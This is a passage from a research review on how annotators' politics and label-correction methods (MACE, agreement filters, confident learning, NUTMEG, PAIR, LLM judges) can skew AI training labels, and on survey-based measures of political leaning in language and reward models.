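Another approach is to change the question instead of the text. Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024), in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, asked 810 Democrats and 780 Republicans whether short political statements were arguments, then asked them to guess how other participants had answered. The reasoning is that people may know that their own side sees things differently, and may allow for this when predicting how others will answer.

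Participants read a definition of an argument, then rated each statement on a slider from 0 (definitely not an argument) to 1 (definitely an argument). One statement said that a higher minimum wage would stimulate the economy and help people out of poverty. Another said that more guns meant less crime. Participants had to judge whether each statement fitted the definition, not whether they agreed with it. Earlier work, however, had found that the political gap in such ratings varied with the wording of the instructions.

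Participants guessed the average rating by giving a lower and an upper limit for it, and the researchers took the midpoint as the guess. In the first experiment, with 1,260 participants, the target was the average rating of a group that was half Democrats and half Republicans. Half of the participants could also earn a bonus based on their interval. An interval that missed the true average earned nothing, and among intervals that contained it, narrower ones earned more. For example, an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 would score 0.8 if it contained the average, while one from 0.2 to 0.8 would score only 0.4.

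The bonus made no statistically significant difference to the guesses (p = 0.07 for Democratic statements and 0.88 for Republican ones), so developers could use the method without paying one.

The gap between the two parties' median answers was much smaller in their guesses than in their own ratings. It fell from 0.15 to 0.02 for statements reflecting a Democratic position, and from 0.14 to 0.01 for Republican statements.

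| Statements and question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic statements, own rating | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Democratic statements, guess | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| Republican statements, own rating | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Republican statements, guess | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.49 |

Some of the reduction in the gap between the parties comes from everyone giving less varied answers, as the spread of the guesses was about half that of the ratings. In standard deviations, the gap fell from about 0.36 to about 0.2, so by this measure more than half of it remained.

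A smaller gap could also mean only that both parties make the same guess, perhaps by putting the interval near the middle of the scale. Jakobsen and colleagues checked this by asking 330 people in a second experiment to guess the Democratic and Republican averages separately. The guesses moved in different directions for the two parties, so participants were thinking about the groups rather than choosing the midpoint. But they exaggerated how firmly Republicans rejected the Democratic statements.

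The exaggeration mainly affected Democratic statements. In the first experiment, moving from ratings to guesses lowered the average for Democratic statements from 0.67 to 0.58 and left the average for Republican statements almost unchanged. The drop of about 0.1 is as large as the partisan gap that the method was meant to remove. The researchers considered all the statements to be arguments, so by their standard the guesses for Democratic statements were also less accurate than the ratings. The experiment used only two statements from each side, and a different selection might tilt the other way. Even so, the method reduced disagreement between the parties while changing the labels for one side's statements more than the other's.

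Guesses still have an advantage when there are few annotators. The researchers repeatedly drew small samples of ratings and guesses and compared each sample's average with the average rating of all participants. Guesses came closer when there were fewer than 19 annotators per statement, or up to about 40 when all the annotators belonged to one party. Guesses vary less by chance than ratings do, but adding annotators does not remove an error they share, as in the 1,000-label example. Here the shared error is the mistake about Republicans. Since a typical project collects between one and five labels per item, using guesses could be worthwhile.

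The selection of statements limits how far the results generalize. Jakobsen and colleagues tried 14 statements in a pilot, kept six on which the parties' ratings differed, and based their main analysis on the four with the largest differences. Selecting divisive statements is a sensible way to test a remedy, but it can't show how often ordinary items divide annotators by party. Even among these four statements, the gap was unstable. In the second experiment, the medians differed by only 0.05 for Democratic statements and 0.10 for Republican ones before anyone guessed.

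A reviewer who asks whether most people would accept a label is making a similar guess. Reviewers with exaggerated ideas about the other party may overturn labels because they misjudge what most people would accept.

### Judging whether a text is biased

Two recent experiments come closer to a corrector's task, because people with known politics judged whether a text was slanted. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) recruited 7,434 Americans and assigned each one four of 20 issues, which included abortion, gun control and school vouchers. Participants stated their position on an issue, read one AI answer to a question about it, and rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is biased against my view." They did not know which model had written the answer or what instructions it had received.

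The researchers converted agreement to a score from 0 to 1. Answers written from the conservative side of an issue received an average score of 0.74 from people on that side and 0.48 from people on the liberal side. Answers from the liberal side received 0.75 from liberals and 0.47 from conservatives. Because the researchers assigned answers at random, this is good evidence that readers' positions affect how they rate the same kind of text. The gaps were similar in size, at 0.26 and 0.28, but that does not settle whether the left and the right are equally prone to motivated reasoning.

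A balanced answer, with one paragraph of equal length for each side, averaged an approval score of 0.68 from conservatives and 0.69 from liberals. People who disagree about a policy can therefore often agree on a description of the debate. But on abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued their side, and on moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant complained about a balanced answer on school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". A reviewer with that view would plausibly flag an even-handed answer as biased.

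Pilot studies had attracted too many liberals, so the researchers set quotas by political leaning. The places for liberals and moderates filled within a few days. The researchers then reopened the survey to conservatives alone and raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00. A developer who recruited annotators from the same platform without quotas would probably get a pool that leaned left.

The other experiment, by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, asked people directly about partisan slant. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 head-to-head evaluations of anonymized answers from 24 models on 30 topics. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers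 as leaning left. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw it in the models of all eight companies rather than seven.

Democrats and Republicans in this experiment agreed on the direction of the slant but differed on its size. That difference could matter a good deal in correction, where a reviewer has to decide whether an item is biased enough to flag. Suppose reviewers score slant from 0 to 10 and flag anything at 5 or above. If a Democrat scores a left-leaning answer at 4 and a Republican scores it at 6, only the Republican flags it, even though both noticed the same lean. The experiment can't show which reviewer is right, because it measured only perceptions. Harrison reports Hall's point that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct.

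Annotators' politics seems to matter most when an item is open to interpretation. Almost everyone could identify a party's position when the sentence stated it, but people were divided over what counts as racist and over answers that argued for one side of a policy. The distinction is not sharp, since liking a speaker affected ratings even of statements that professionals had checked. The rent-control pair is value-laden, and a reviewer of its label would have as much latitude as the annotator did. The reviewer would also see the annotator's choice and perhaps a written reason. None of these experiments showed participants another person's label, so their results can't establish how either would affect the reviewer's verdict.

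## Tests of the algorithms and models that correct labels

The participants in those experiments never saw another person's label, but most correction algorithms depend on comparing labels with one another. Tests of these algorithms provide direct evidence about correction, but few involve politics, so their relevance to political skew depends on where each algorithm gets its standard for a correct label.

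### MACE

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a widely used program for combining labels from several annotators. In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (2013), Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues designed it for crowdsourcing sites, where some people click through tasks without reading them so they can earn more.

In MACE's model, every item has one true label, which nobody observes. Each annotator has a competence, the probability that they make a real attempt on any given item. Annotators always give the true label when they make an attempt, and otherwise they are "spamming", which means picking a label from habit, such as always choosing the first option. MACE searches for the true labels, competences and habits that best explain the recorded labels. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators can try and still be wrong, but they wanted a simple model.

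Suppose five annotators, each with a competence of 0.8, compare the two rent-control answers. If spammers choose either answer with equal probability, each annotator gives the true label 90% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5). When four choose the answer sympathetic to rent caps and one chooses the other, the odds that the sympathetic answer is the true label are 9³, or 729 to 1. If that answer is true, the fifth annotator must have been spamming, because in the model only spamming can produce a wrong label. If this keeps happening, that annotator's estimated competence falls and their labels count for less on every item, including non-political ones. The model therefore treats an annotator who always prefers the answer against rent caps much like one who always presses the same button.

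In MACE, a few annotators with high estimated competence can outweigh a larger number with low competence. But the estimates depend on how well each annotator agrees with the answers that the model has inferred, so a large group whose members agree with each other tends to determine the answers used to judge everyone else.

MACE estimates annotators' competence well when there is a right answer. On three language tasks with expert answers, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the competence scores from its best version correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with annotators' real accuracy. None of the tasks required a political judgment. Hovy and colleagues intended MACE to weight annotators' labels without discarding anyone, but other researchers have since removed annotators with low scores.

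### Agreement filters

An agreement filter is a simpler method. It measures how much each annotator agrees with the others, often using Cohen's kappa to correct for chance, and removes the annotators with the lowest average agreement. By design, it uses the majority's judgments as the standard.

For example, in a pool of 100 annotators, 70 might always choose the answer favouring rent caps and 30 always choose the other. Each supporter of caps agrees with 69 of the other 99 people, and each opponent with 29, so the filter ranks all 30 opponents at the bottom. Removing the lowest 15 raises the supporters' share of the pool from 70% to 82%. If only a tenth of the items were political and everyone agreed on the rest, the gap between the two groups' scores would shrink from about 40 percentage points to 4, and ordinary carelessness could hide it.

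Hovy and colleagues point out that such filters have "no natural stopping point". Deleting the annotator who disagrees most always improves agreement, until only one remains.

Some recent systems act before the annotator gives a label. *Minority Reports* (2025) describes an image-labelling system that predicts whether an annotator will disagree with the eventual majority and can cancel the assignment. In simulations it cut 35% of repeat labels while almost perfectly preserving the majority-vote results, with a score of 0.997 out of 1. This saving is sensible when the question is what an image shows, but on a contested political question the same score would show only that the system had reproduced the majority's view with fewer labels.

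### Confident learning

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang introduced in 2021, can work with one label per item, whereas MACE and agreement filters need several. *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the steps. A developer first trains a classifier on the labelled data and uses it to estimate the probability of each possible label for each item. Each label's threshold is the average probability that the classifier gives that label on the items recorded with it. The method flags an item as probably mislabelled if the classifier's most probable label differs from the recorded one and has a probability above its own threshold. The developer can then remove the flagged items and train again.

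The majority's influence is harder to see here, because no two people need to have labelled the same item. The classifier learns how annotators usually label items of a given kind, so it picks up the majority's view. Suppose annotators mark 2,000 equally fair answers on rent control as biased or not biased, with one annotator per answer. Half the answers argue for caps and half against, and most of the annotators favour caps.

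| Answers | Marked "biased" | Marked "not biased" | Flagged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 against caps | 700 | 300 | The 300 "not biased" |
| 1,000 for caps | 300 | 700 | The 300 "biased" |

If the classifier can tell only which side an answer takes, it gives "biased" a probability of 0.7 for answers against caps and 0.3 for answers for caps. The threshold for both labels is 0.58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The method therefore flags all 600 labels that depart from the pool's usual pattern. Once the developer removes those answers, every remaining answer against caps is labelled "biased" and every remaining answer for caps is labelled "not biased".

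All 600 flagged labels favoured the case against caps, but counting them by label would give 300 "biased" and 300 "not biased", which looks balanced. A real classifier would use more information than which side an answer takes, and real answers would differ in fairness, so the effect would usually be weaker. But the example shows how confident learning can turn a moderate leaning into a complete one without comparing any two annotators.

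### A test with known spammers

To test whether filters remove the right people, researchers need datasets that still include the labels of people the creators rejected. Such datasets are rare, and Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and found only two that met their criteria.

The first, DICES-350, contains judgments of harmful language. Each of its 123 annotators rated the same 350 items on a three-point scale. The second is a survey in which 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, used a seven-point scale to answer 16 questions about their experiences of the work. Each dataset's creators had combined several kinds of evidence, including attention checks, to identify spammers. They identified 19 in DICES-350 and 40 in the survey.

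Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators separately by MACE competence, average Cohen's kappa and CrowdTruth score. CrowdTruth also rewards agreement but penalises disagreement less on ambiguous items. They then removed growing numbers of the lowest-ranked annotators and compared the results with those from removing annotators at random.

The filters rarely did better than removing nobody. Removing nobody classifies 85% of the DICES annotators and 81% of the Mechanical Turk workers correctly, because those are the shares who were genuine. Removing a spammer raises accuracy and removing a genuine annotator lowers it equally, so a filter beats this baseline only if more than half the people it removes are spammers. On the Mechanical Turk data, no method beat the baseline at any cutoff. On DICES, MACE and kappa beat it when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and did best at 2–4%,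 or roughly two to five people. CrowdTruth soon fell below the baseline as it removed more people.

Most spammers had answered too much like genuine annotators to be identified from their labels. The few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, whereas agreement filters work best against people who answer at random. Fleisig and colleagues confirmed this by adding simulated spammers. All three methods could detect those who answered at random. When the simulated spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed to detect them on both datasets. MACE identified them perfectly on DICES but failed on the Mechanical Turk survey, probably because the genuine answers there clustered around the same value.

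As the filters removed more people, they also reduced the variety of opinion in the data, and CrowdTruth reduced it fastest. On the Mechanical Turk survey, average labels stayed close to those of the genuine annotators until the filters had removed about 5% of the pool, then drifted away. On DICES, they drifted away much sooner with CrowdTruth than with the other methods. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators on the basis of their labels alone. Spammers made up 15% and 19% of the two pools, so following that advice leaves most of them in the data.

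This is the strongest direct evidence that common filters can mistake dissent for poor work. But the study measured how much disagreement was lost and how average labels changed, not whether the changes favored a political side. The filters would be one-sided if the dissenters in a pool mostly belonged to one political side. That is plausible when the pool itself leans politically, but it can't be tested with these data. The study also used only two datasets, whose creators may have wrongly classified some people as spammers.

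Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding evidence from outside the labels, such as how long an annotator spends on a task or how they do on test questions with known answers. Time spent seems particularly useful for political items, because it doesn't directly depend on whether the annotator shares the majority's view.

### Separate standards for separate groups

Several researchers have tried to protect minority views by judging annotators by their own group's standard. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) keeps most of MACE's structure but assumes that each item has one true label for each group of annotators. A conservative who disagrees with liberals but agrees with other conservatives would no longer count as spamming.

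A test of NUTMEG used simulated data with 150 annotators, 80% from a majority group and 20% from a minority. Each of 500 items received five labels. As the groups disagreed on a larger share of items, MACE and majority voting continued to recover the majority's labels but increasingly lost the minority's. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels. Its estimates of annotators' competence also correlated more strongly with their true competence, at 0.81 compared with 0.58 for MACE.

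NUTMEG needs enough people from each group. In a second simulation, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a minority that made up 30% of the pool, but a 10% minority would have needed more than 15. In tests on real ratings, using NUTMEG's labels improved models that predicted judgments of politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

NUTMEG addresses only part of the problem with motivated labels. It still compares each annotator with the majority of their group, so it could still treat a Republican whose views are unusual for the party as a spammer. If nearly everyone in a party excuses omissions that help their side, the method would treat that bias as the group's true judgment and preserve it. The developer must also decide how to combine the groups' labels before training a single reward model.

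Developers also often don't know which group an annotator belongs to. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) avoids this problem by grouping annotators according to how often they agree with each other. Models trained on these clusters outperformed models trained on majority votes and separate models for each annotator. The clusters might reflect annotators' politics or how strictly they apply the guidelines. As the earlier analysis of groups A and B showed, developers cannot tell from the labels alone which cluster is biased.

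Confident learning has a group-specific form too. In *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023) train a separate classifier and set separate thresholds for each group. The groups are made up of the people the data describe, not the annotators. They simulated 10,000 records, 30% of them from a minority group, and mislabeled 40% of the minority's positive cases as negative and 20% of the majority's negative cases as positive.

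Ordinary confident learning left a higher share of the minority's positive cases mislabelled as negative than deleting records at random did. Its single classifier had mostly learned the majority's pattern, and the method also removed many correct positive labels from the minority. The separate classifiers did much better. In a test on hate speech aimed at young adults or older people, they found more of the faulty labels than the ordinary method, with similar precision. The test used a more expensive measure, covering eight aspects of each post, as its reference for which labels were faulty.

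A developer could apply the same idea to politics by training one classifier on left-favouring answers and another on right-favouring ones. In the rent-control example, a classifier trained only on answers against caps could not use an answer's side to predict its label, so it would not flag the 300 dissenting labels on that basis. It also could not detect that 700 "biased" labels were too many. Separate classifiers would therefore stop the correction from amplifying the pool's leaning, but would leave the original leaning in place.

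Zhang and colleagues raise the related concern that a classifier may give a correct label a low probability because it has seen few similar examples. Their variant limits the influence of very confident predictions on the thresholds, which makes correctly labelled records from under-represented groups more likely to be kept. The same problem could affect records expressing political views that are rare in the training data.

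### Accurate correction and fair results

A correction method can restore many labels without improving fairness much. In *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023) compared six methods that rewrite suspect labels. They treated the existing labels in standard datasets as correct, then changed some to favour one group. They applied each method and trained a classifier on the corrected data.

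The method that restored the original labels most faithfully produced classifiers barely fairer than those trained on the biased labels. Another method, which relabels items by cluster, kept discrimination lowest but made the classifiers less accurate. A hybrid of clustering and classification gave the best compromise. The main fairness measure was the gap between the two groups' false positive rates, so a classifier can score well by making mistakes about both groups equally often.

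These results fit the 1,000-label example, in which balance depended on how evenly the corrector made its errors. They are weaker evidence of how well any particular method would work on political labels. The researchers injected the bias themselves and chose the favoured group arbitrarily in each dataset, so the patterns may differ from those of real prejudice.

### Replicating the labels of missing groups

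PAIR (Population-Aligned Instance Replication) copies labels from under-represented groups until the pool matches a target population, rather than trying to find bad labels. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, adapted it from the weighting that survey researchers use when a sample does not resemble the public.

Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the annotator pool. If two groups each make up half the population, but group A supplies two thirds of the annotators and group B one third, the weights are 0.75 and 1.5. B's weight is twice A's, so the developer includes each of A's labels once and each of B's twice.

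Some proportions require more copying. In the pool with 70 supporters and 30 opponents of rent caps, doubling the opponents' labels would raise their share to only 46% of the total. To match an evenly split population, the developer would need three copies of every supporter's label and seven of every opponent's.

Eckman and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 tweets. They started with real judgments of whether each tweet was offensive or hateful. They then simulated two types of annotator, one less likely and one more likely than average to object, by 5 to 30 percentage points. They compared four versions of the training data.

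| Version | Labels per tweet from the less sensitive type | Labels per tweet from the more sensitive type |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

The main measure was calibration, or how closely a model's estimated probability that a tweet was offensive matched the share of annotators who called it offensive. The unbalanced data made calibration worse, especially when the two types differed more. Models trained on the adjusted data did about as well as those trained on representative data. But all four versions scored similarly on yes-or-no accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the skew.

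PAIR did not help with hate speech across the full set of tweets, perhaps because annotators rarely applied that label. It showed signs of helping on tweets that had split the original annotators fairly evenly. This is encouraging for political material, where disputed items matter most, but the simulation included only one draw of each dataset.

The larger limitation is that, in the simulation, the researchers knew each annotator's type, and type alone explained the differences in labelling. A real developer has to know which traits influence the labels, collect accurate data on those traits from annotators, and find reliable figures for the same traits in the population. Matching on age and education would do little if political views caused the skew and varied widely within each age group. Someone must also choose the population, which raises the problem of the outside reference again.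 Because PAIR copies labels without judging them, a careless or motivated annotator from a small group gains influence along with everyone else in that group.

### Language models as correctors

Developers can also ask a language model to judge labels, as in the cleaning method that used GPT-4o to score both answers in a pair. The model's standard comes from its own training, so it does not have to rely on the pool's majority. This could help when the pool leans politically, but the method applies any political lean in the model to the whole dataset.

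*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents a statistical procedure for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators. For subjective tasks, it recommends taking minority opinions into account, for instance by giving higher quality scores to "more sensitive annotators". This would protect people who notice offence that others miss, but it could also skew a political comparison, since Sap and colleagues found in their first study that conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less racist than liberals did. Whether the adjustment is justified depends on which group's ratings were better, which cannot be determined from sensitivity alone.

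*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested how models themselves classify political texts. It gave three models 280 tweets about abortion and asked whether each author was for it, against it or neither. According to the dataset's reference labels, 67.5% were against, 16.4% were in favour and 16.1% took no stance. The models classified far fewer tweets as against abortion than the reference labels did, under each of four sets of instructions.

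| Instructions | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Emphasis on safety and fairness | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| Told to act as a labelling function | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Asked to reason first | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

These were labelling tests, but they imply a minimum error rate for a model used to correct labels. The reference labels put 189 tweets in the "against" category, and under plain instructions Zephyr put only 78 there. Even if all 78 were correct, Zephyr disagreed with the other 111 reference labels, or 59%. The minimum for Mistral and Qwen is 35%. A developer who treated each disagreement as an annotator's error would have overturned many labels that matched the reference.

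It is less clear that the models were one-sided. They moved tweets mainly into the "neither" category, which Kotte calls neutrality bias. The sample contained about four times as many tweets against abortion as in favour, so a model that moved both kinds to "neither" at the same rate would still remove many more "against" labels. A fair test would need similar numbers of equally explicit tweets on each side.

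Mistral's figure varied by almost 17 percentage points depending on the wording of the instructions, and it was lowest when they emphasised safety and fairness. A developer could therefore change which labels a model flags by rewording the instructions, without intending any political effect.

A model can also get the total right while mislabeling individual tweets. On a separate hate-speech task, Zephyr marked 43.0% of tweets as hateful, exactly the correct share. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly marked 23.9% of the others, and the two kinds of error cancelled out in the total.

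*BiasLab* (Solaiman, 2025) compared people with GPT-4o on a task closer to detecting political slant. Two crowd workers read excerpts from each of 300 American news articles from 2016 to 2018 and rated their tone towards each major party. GPT-4o received the same excerpts. Solaiman compared the resulting labels with published ratings of the outlets and reports that both the workers and GPT-4o tended to read subtly right-leaning articles as neutral or left-leaning.

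The published figures support the narrower conclusion that the workers' labels matched the outlet less often for right-leaning articles (44%) than for left-leaning ones (56%), mostly because the workers called a larger share of the right-leaning articles neutral or could not agree on them. Right-leaning outlets supplied 202 of the articles and left-leaning ones 98, so mistakes about right-leaning articles would be more common even if the workers judged both sides equally well. The published precision and recall imply that they labelled about 38 right-leaning articles as left and about 17 left-leaning articles as right, which are nearly equal shares of each group (19% and 17%).

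GPT-4o matched the outlet's rating for 59% of articles, compared with 48% for the workers. Its most common error was labeling right-leaning articles as left-leaning, but the makeup of the sample could explain at least part of that too. The outlet ratings are also a rough reference, because a conservative newspaper can publish a neutral report, and a reader who correctly called it neutral would be counted as wrong. The study also didn't record the workers' politics, so it cannot show whether left-leaning readers caused the pattern.

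All four models are now old. GPT-4o was released in 2024, and Kotte's three, released in 2023 and 2024, were small open models with about 7 billion parameters each. Kotte warns that their error rates may not apply to larger systems. A developer choosing a corrector in late 2026 would have much more capable models available, but greater capability alone would not make a model's standard of neutrality politically balanced.

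## Whose opinions fine-tuned models and reward models reflect

If a person or language model introduces a political leaning when correcting labels, that leaning should show up in the answers of the model trained on them. Researchers have measured the leanings of many finished models, usually with opinion surveys. These measurements are indirect evidence about correction, because a finished model's answers also reflect its training text, its annotators and its developer's rules, and developers rarely publish enough to separate these effects.

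### OpinionQA and the alignment score

Much of this research follows a method that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They turned 15 Pew Research Center polls into OpinionQA, a test of 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and health. The polls show how the American public and 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over, answered each question.

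The researchers showed a model each question with its lettered answers and recorded the probability it gave each letter. They set aside the option to refuse and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 100%. A model that gives answer A a probability of 30% is then comparable to a population in which 30% of people choose A.

The opinion alignment score measures how closely two such distributions match. It uses the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving all the probability by one answer counts as a distance of 1. For a question with N answers, the score is 1 − distance / (N − 1). The average over all questions ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

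Suppose a survey asks how much landlords are to blame for high rents, and two groups answer as follows. The figures are invented.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Conservatives | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

A model that always answers "a great deal" would have to move 25% of its probability one step, 10% two steps and 5% three steps to match the liberals. The distance is 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.60, so the score is 1 − 0.60/3 = 0.80. The distance from the conservatives is 2.0, for a score of 0.33. The score for liberals is well below 1, even though the model always gives their most common answer, because 40% of them chose something else.

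### Base models and tuned models in 2023

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models trained only on internet text, and the other five had also been tuned with human feedback. None of the nine matched the American public's opinions as closely as even the least typical of the 60 demographic groups did.

The table shows scores for one base model and one tuned model from each company.

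| Group | OpenAI base (davinci) | OpenAI tuned (text-davinci-003) | AI21 base (j1-grande) | AI21 tuned (j1-grande-v2-beta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
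| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

According to Santurkar and colleagues, the base models' answers best matched the opinions of moderates and people with low incomes. OpenAI's tuned models aligned more with liberal, well-educated and well-paid people, while AI21's tuned model kept the base models' pattern.

text-davinci-003 matched every group in the table less well than davinci did, including liberals, so the OpenAI result does not show a model becoming more like liberals. Its score was 0.053 lower for liberals and 0.111 lower for the very conservative, probably mainly because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, as the model in the landlord example does. On contentious topics, its answers came close to the most common view among liberals and moderates but lacked the variety of opinion in either group. For example, it gave Joe Biden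 an approval rating above 99%.

The shift was also less uniform than the summary suggests. Among OpenAI's earlier tuned models, text-davinci-001 matched moderates and liberals almost equally (0.716 and 0.715), and the small text-ada-001 matched conservatives best, though only by 0.001. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which matched liberals best overall, aligned with conservatives on topics such as religion.

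AI21's tuned model did shift slightly towards liberals. The base model's score was 0.019 lower for liberals than for the very conservative, while the tuned model's was 0.010 higher. This change of 0.029 is half the 0.058 between the two OpenAI models. These differences are small, the models may differ in more than their tuning, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that the base model, j1-grande, may itself have had some instruction tuning. Still, the results suggest that the two companies' models differed more in how far they shifted than in which direction.

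### The resemblance to OpenAI's annotators

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's tuned models best matched the opinions of groups resembling the annotators OpenAI had described for InstructGPT, an earlier project. Those annotators were mostly young, Southeast Asian or white, and college-educated. Almost none were 65 or over, and people that age were among the groups the models matched poorly.

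This is suggestive, but the researchers warn that it does not establish a cause, because neither the data nor the annotators behind OpenAI's commercial models were public. The age result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the base models matched people of 65 and over poorly too, before any annotator had influenced them. The resemblance is in traits such as age and education, from which the annotators' politics can only be guessed. OpenAI had also selected these annotators, so any effect they had could have come from the company's choice of annotators.

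### When an undecided model looks partisan

A more basic weakness of the alignment score is that it can make a model with no opinion appear to take a side. A model with no view on landlords, which gives each of the four answers a probability of 25%, scores 0.70 with the liberals in the example and 0.83 with the conservatives. It looks conservative only because the conservatives' answers are closer to an even spread.

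Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) argue in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* that this explains many published results. They gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and found that the models tended to favour particular letters, such as A, whatever the answer said. When they averaged over different answer orders, the base models chose each answer almost equally often. The models then appeared to represent whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. They found the same pattern in other surveys.

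This could explain why Santurkar and colleagues' four base models ranked the demographic groups so similarly. It is less convincing for text-davinci-003, whose answers were far from even, and Santurkar and colleagues report that their findings held when they reordered the options. Still, part of the apparent move from moderate to liberal may come from the tuned models giving consistent answers where the base models did not.

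### Reward models

The labels that correctors change affect reward models more directly than they affect finished chatbots. In 2024, Elle tested seven open reward models on 493 of the OpinionQA questions. Reward models give scores rather than probabilities, so Elle used the softmax function to convert each question's answer scores into shares. Softmax divides e^score for each answer by the sum of e^score over all the answers to that question.

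The reward models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education. This is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's tuned models, which reflected educated, high-income people, but it is not evidence of a conservative leaning. The reward models also aligned well with people with low incomes and those who chose "Other" as their party, but poorly with people with more extreme political ideologies. The overall pattern looks more like that of the 2023 base models.

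The seven models ranked the groups fairly consistently, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement was much higher for income (0.91) and party (0.83) than for education (0.42), so the education finding depends more on the model.

The two studies' results could differ for several reasons. Santurkar and colleagues tested commercial language models trained on private data, whereas Elle tested reward models trained on other, mostly open, data. At least one of these reward models, Starling, came from a project that used AI feedback. Reward models also learn to compare full answers, so scoring a survey option such as "a fair amount" is an unusual task for them.

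The scoring method may matter most. If two reward models prefer the same answer, but one by 0.1 and the other by 2, softmax turns the first preference into a split of 52% to 48% and the second into 88% to 12%. The first model looks undecided and will resemble groups whose members disagree. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied language models, so applying their criticism to reward models is an inference, but it fits another of Elle's findings. On a second dataset, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across reward models, a larger effect than any demographic trait had. Differences in the size of the rewards could produce this range without any difference in opinion.

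Elle also told the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group. This had little effect, and most models matched the groups' opinions better without the instruction. A developer therefore probably can't correct a slanted reward model with a prompt, which makes the quality of its labels more important.

### Newer chatbots

Most tests of later chatbots find that they lean left, though how far depends heavily on the test. Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, gave eight models the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. All eight came out left-leaning and socially libertarian, with economic scores ranging from −0.57 to −0.92 on a scale from −1 (furthest left) to 1 (furthest right).

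Those scores came from a format that allowed only "agree" or "disagree", so a model could not give a balanced answer. The scores also depended on the test's language. Löhr and colleagues report that GPT-4.1-mini scored −0.83 on economics in English and about 0.49 further to the right in Czech, although the model and its training labels were the same.

Harrison reports that when Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked users to compare models' answers, the left slant users saw varied widely between companies. Users saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's, and the second-strongest in models from xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. Models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral on average.

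In June 2026 the Washington Post tested whether chatbots give both sides of political arguments. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. Even xAI's Grok and Gab's Arya, which their makers present as conservative alternatives, leaned left more often than not. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes the same contrast between ChatGPT and Gemini.

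OpenAI's and Google's models are at opposite ends in both tests, but DeepSeek's are near neutral in one and strongly left-leaning in the other. The two tests used different models, about a year apart, and measured different things. An answer that argues only one side might still seem mild to many readers.

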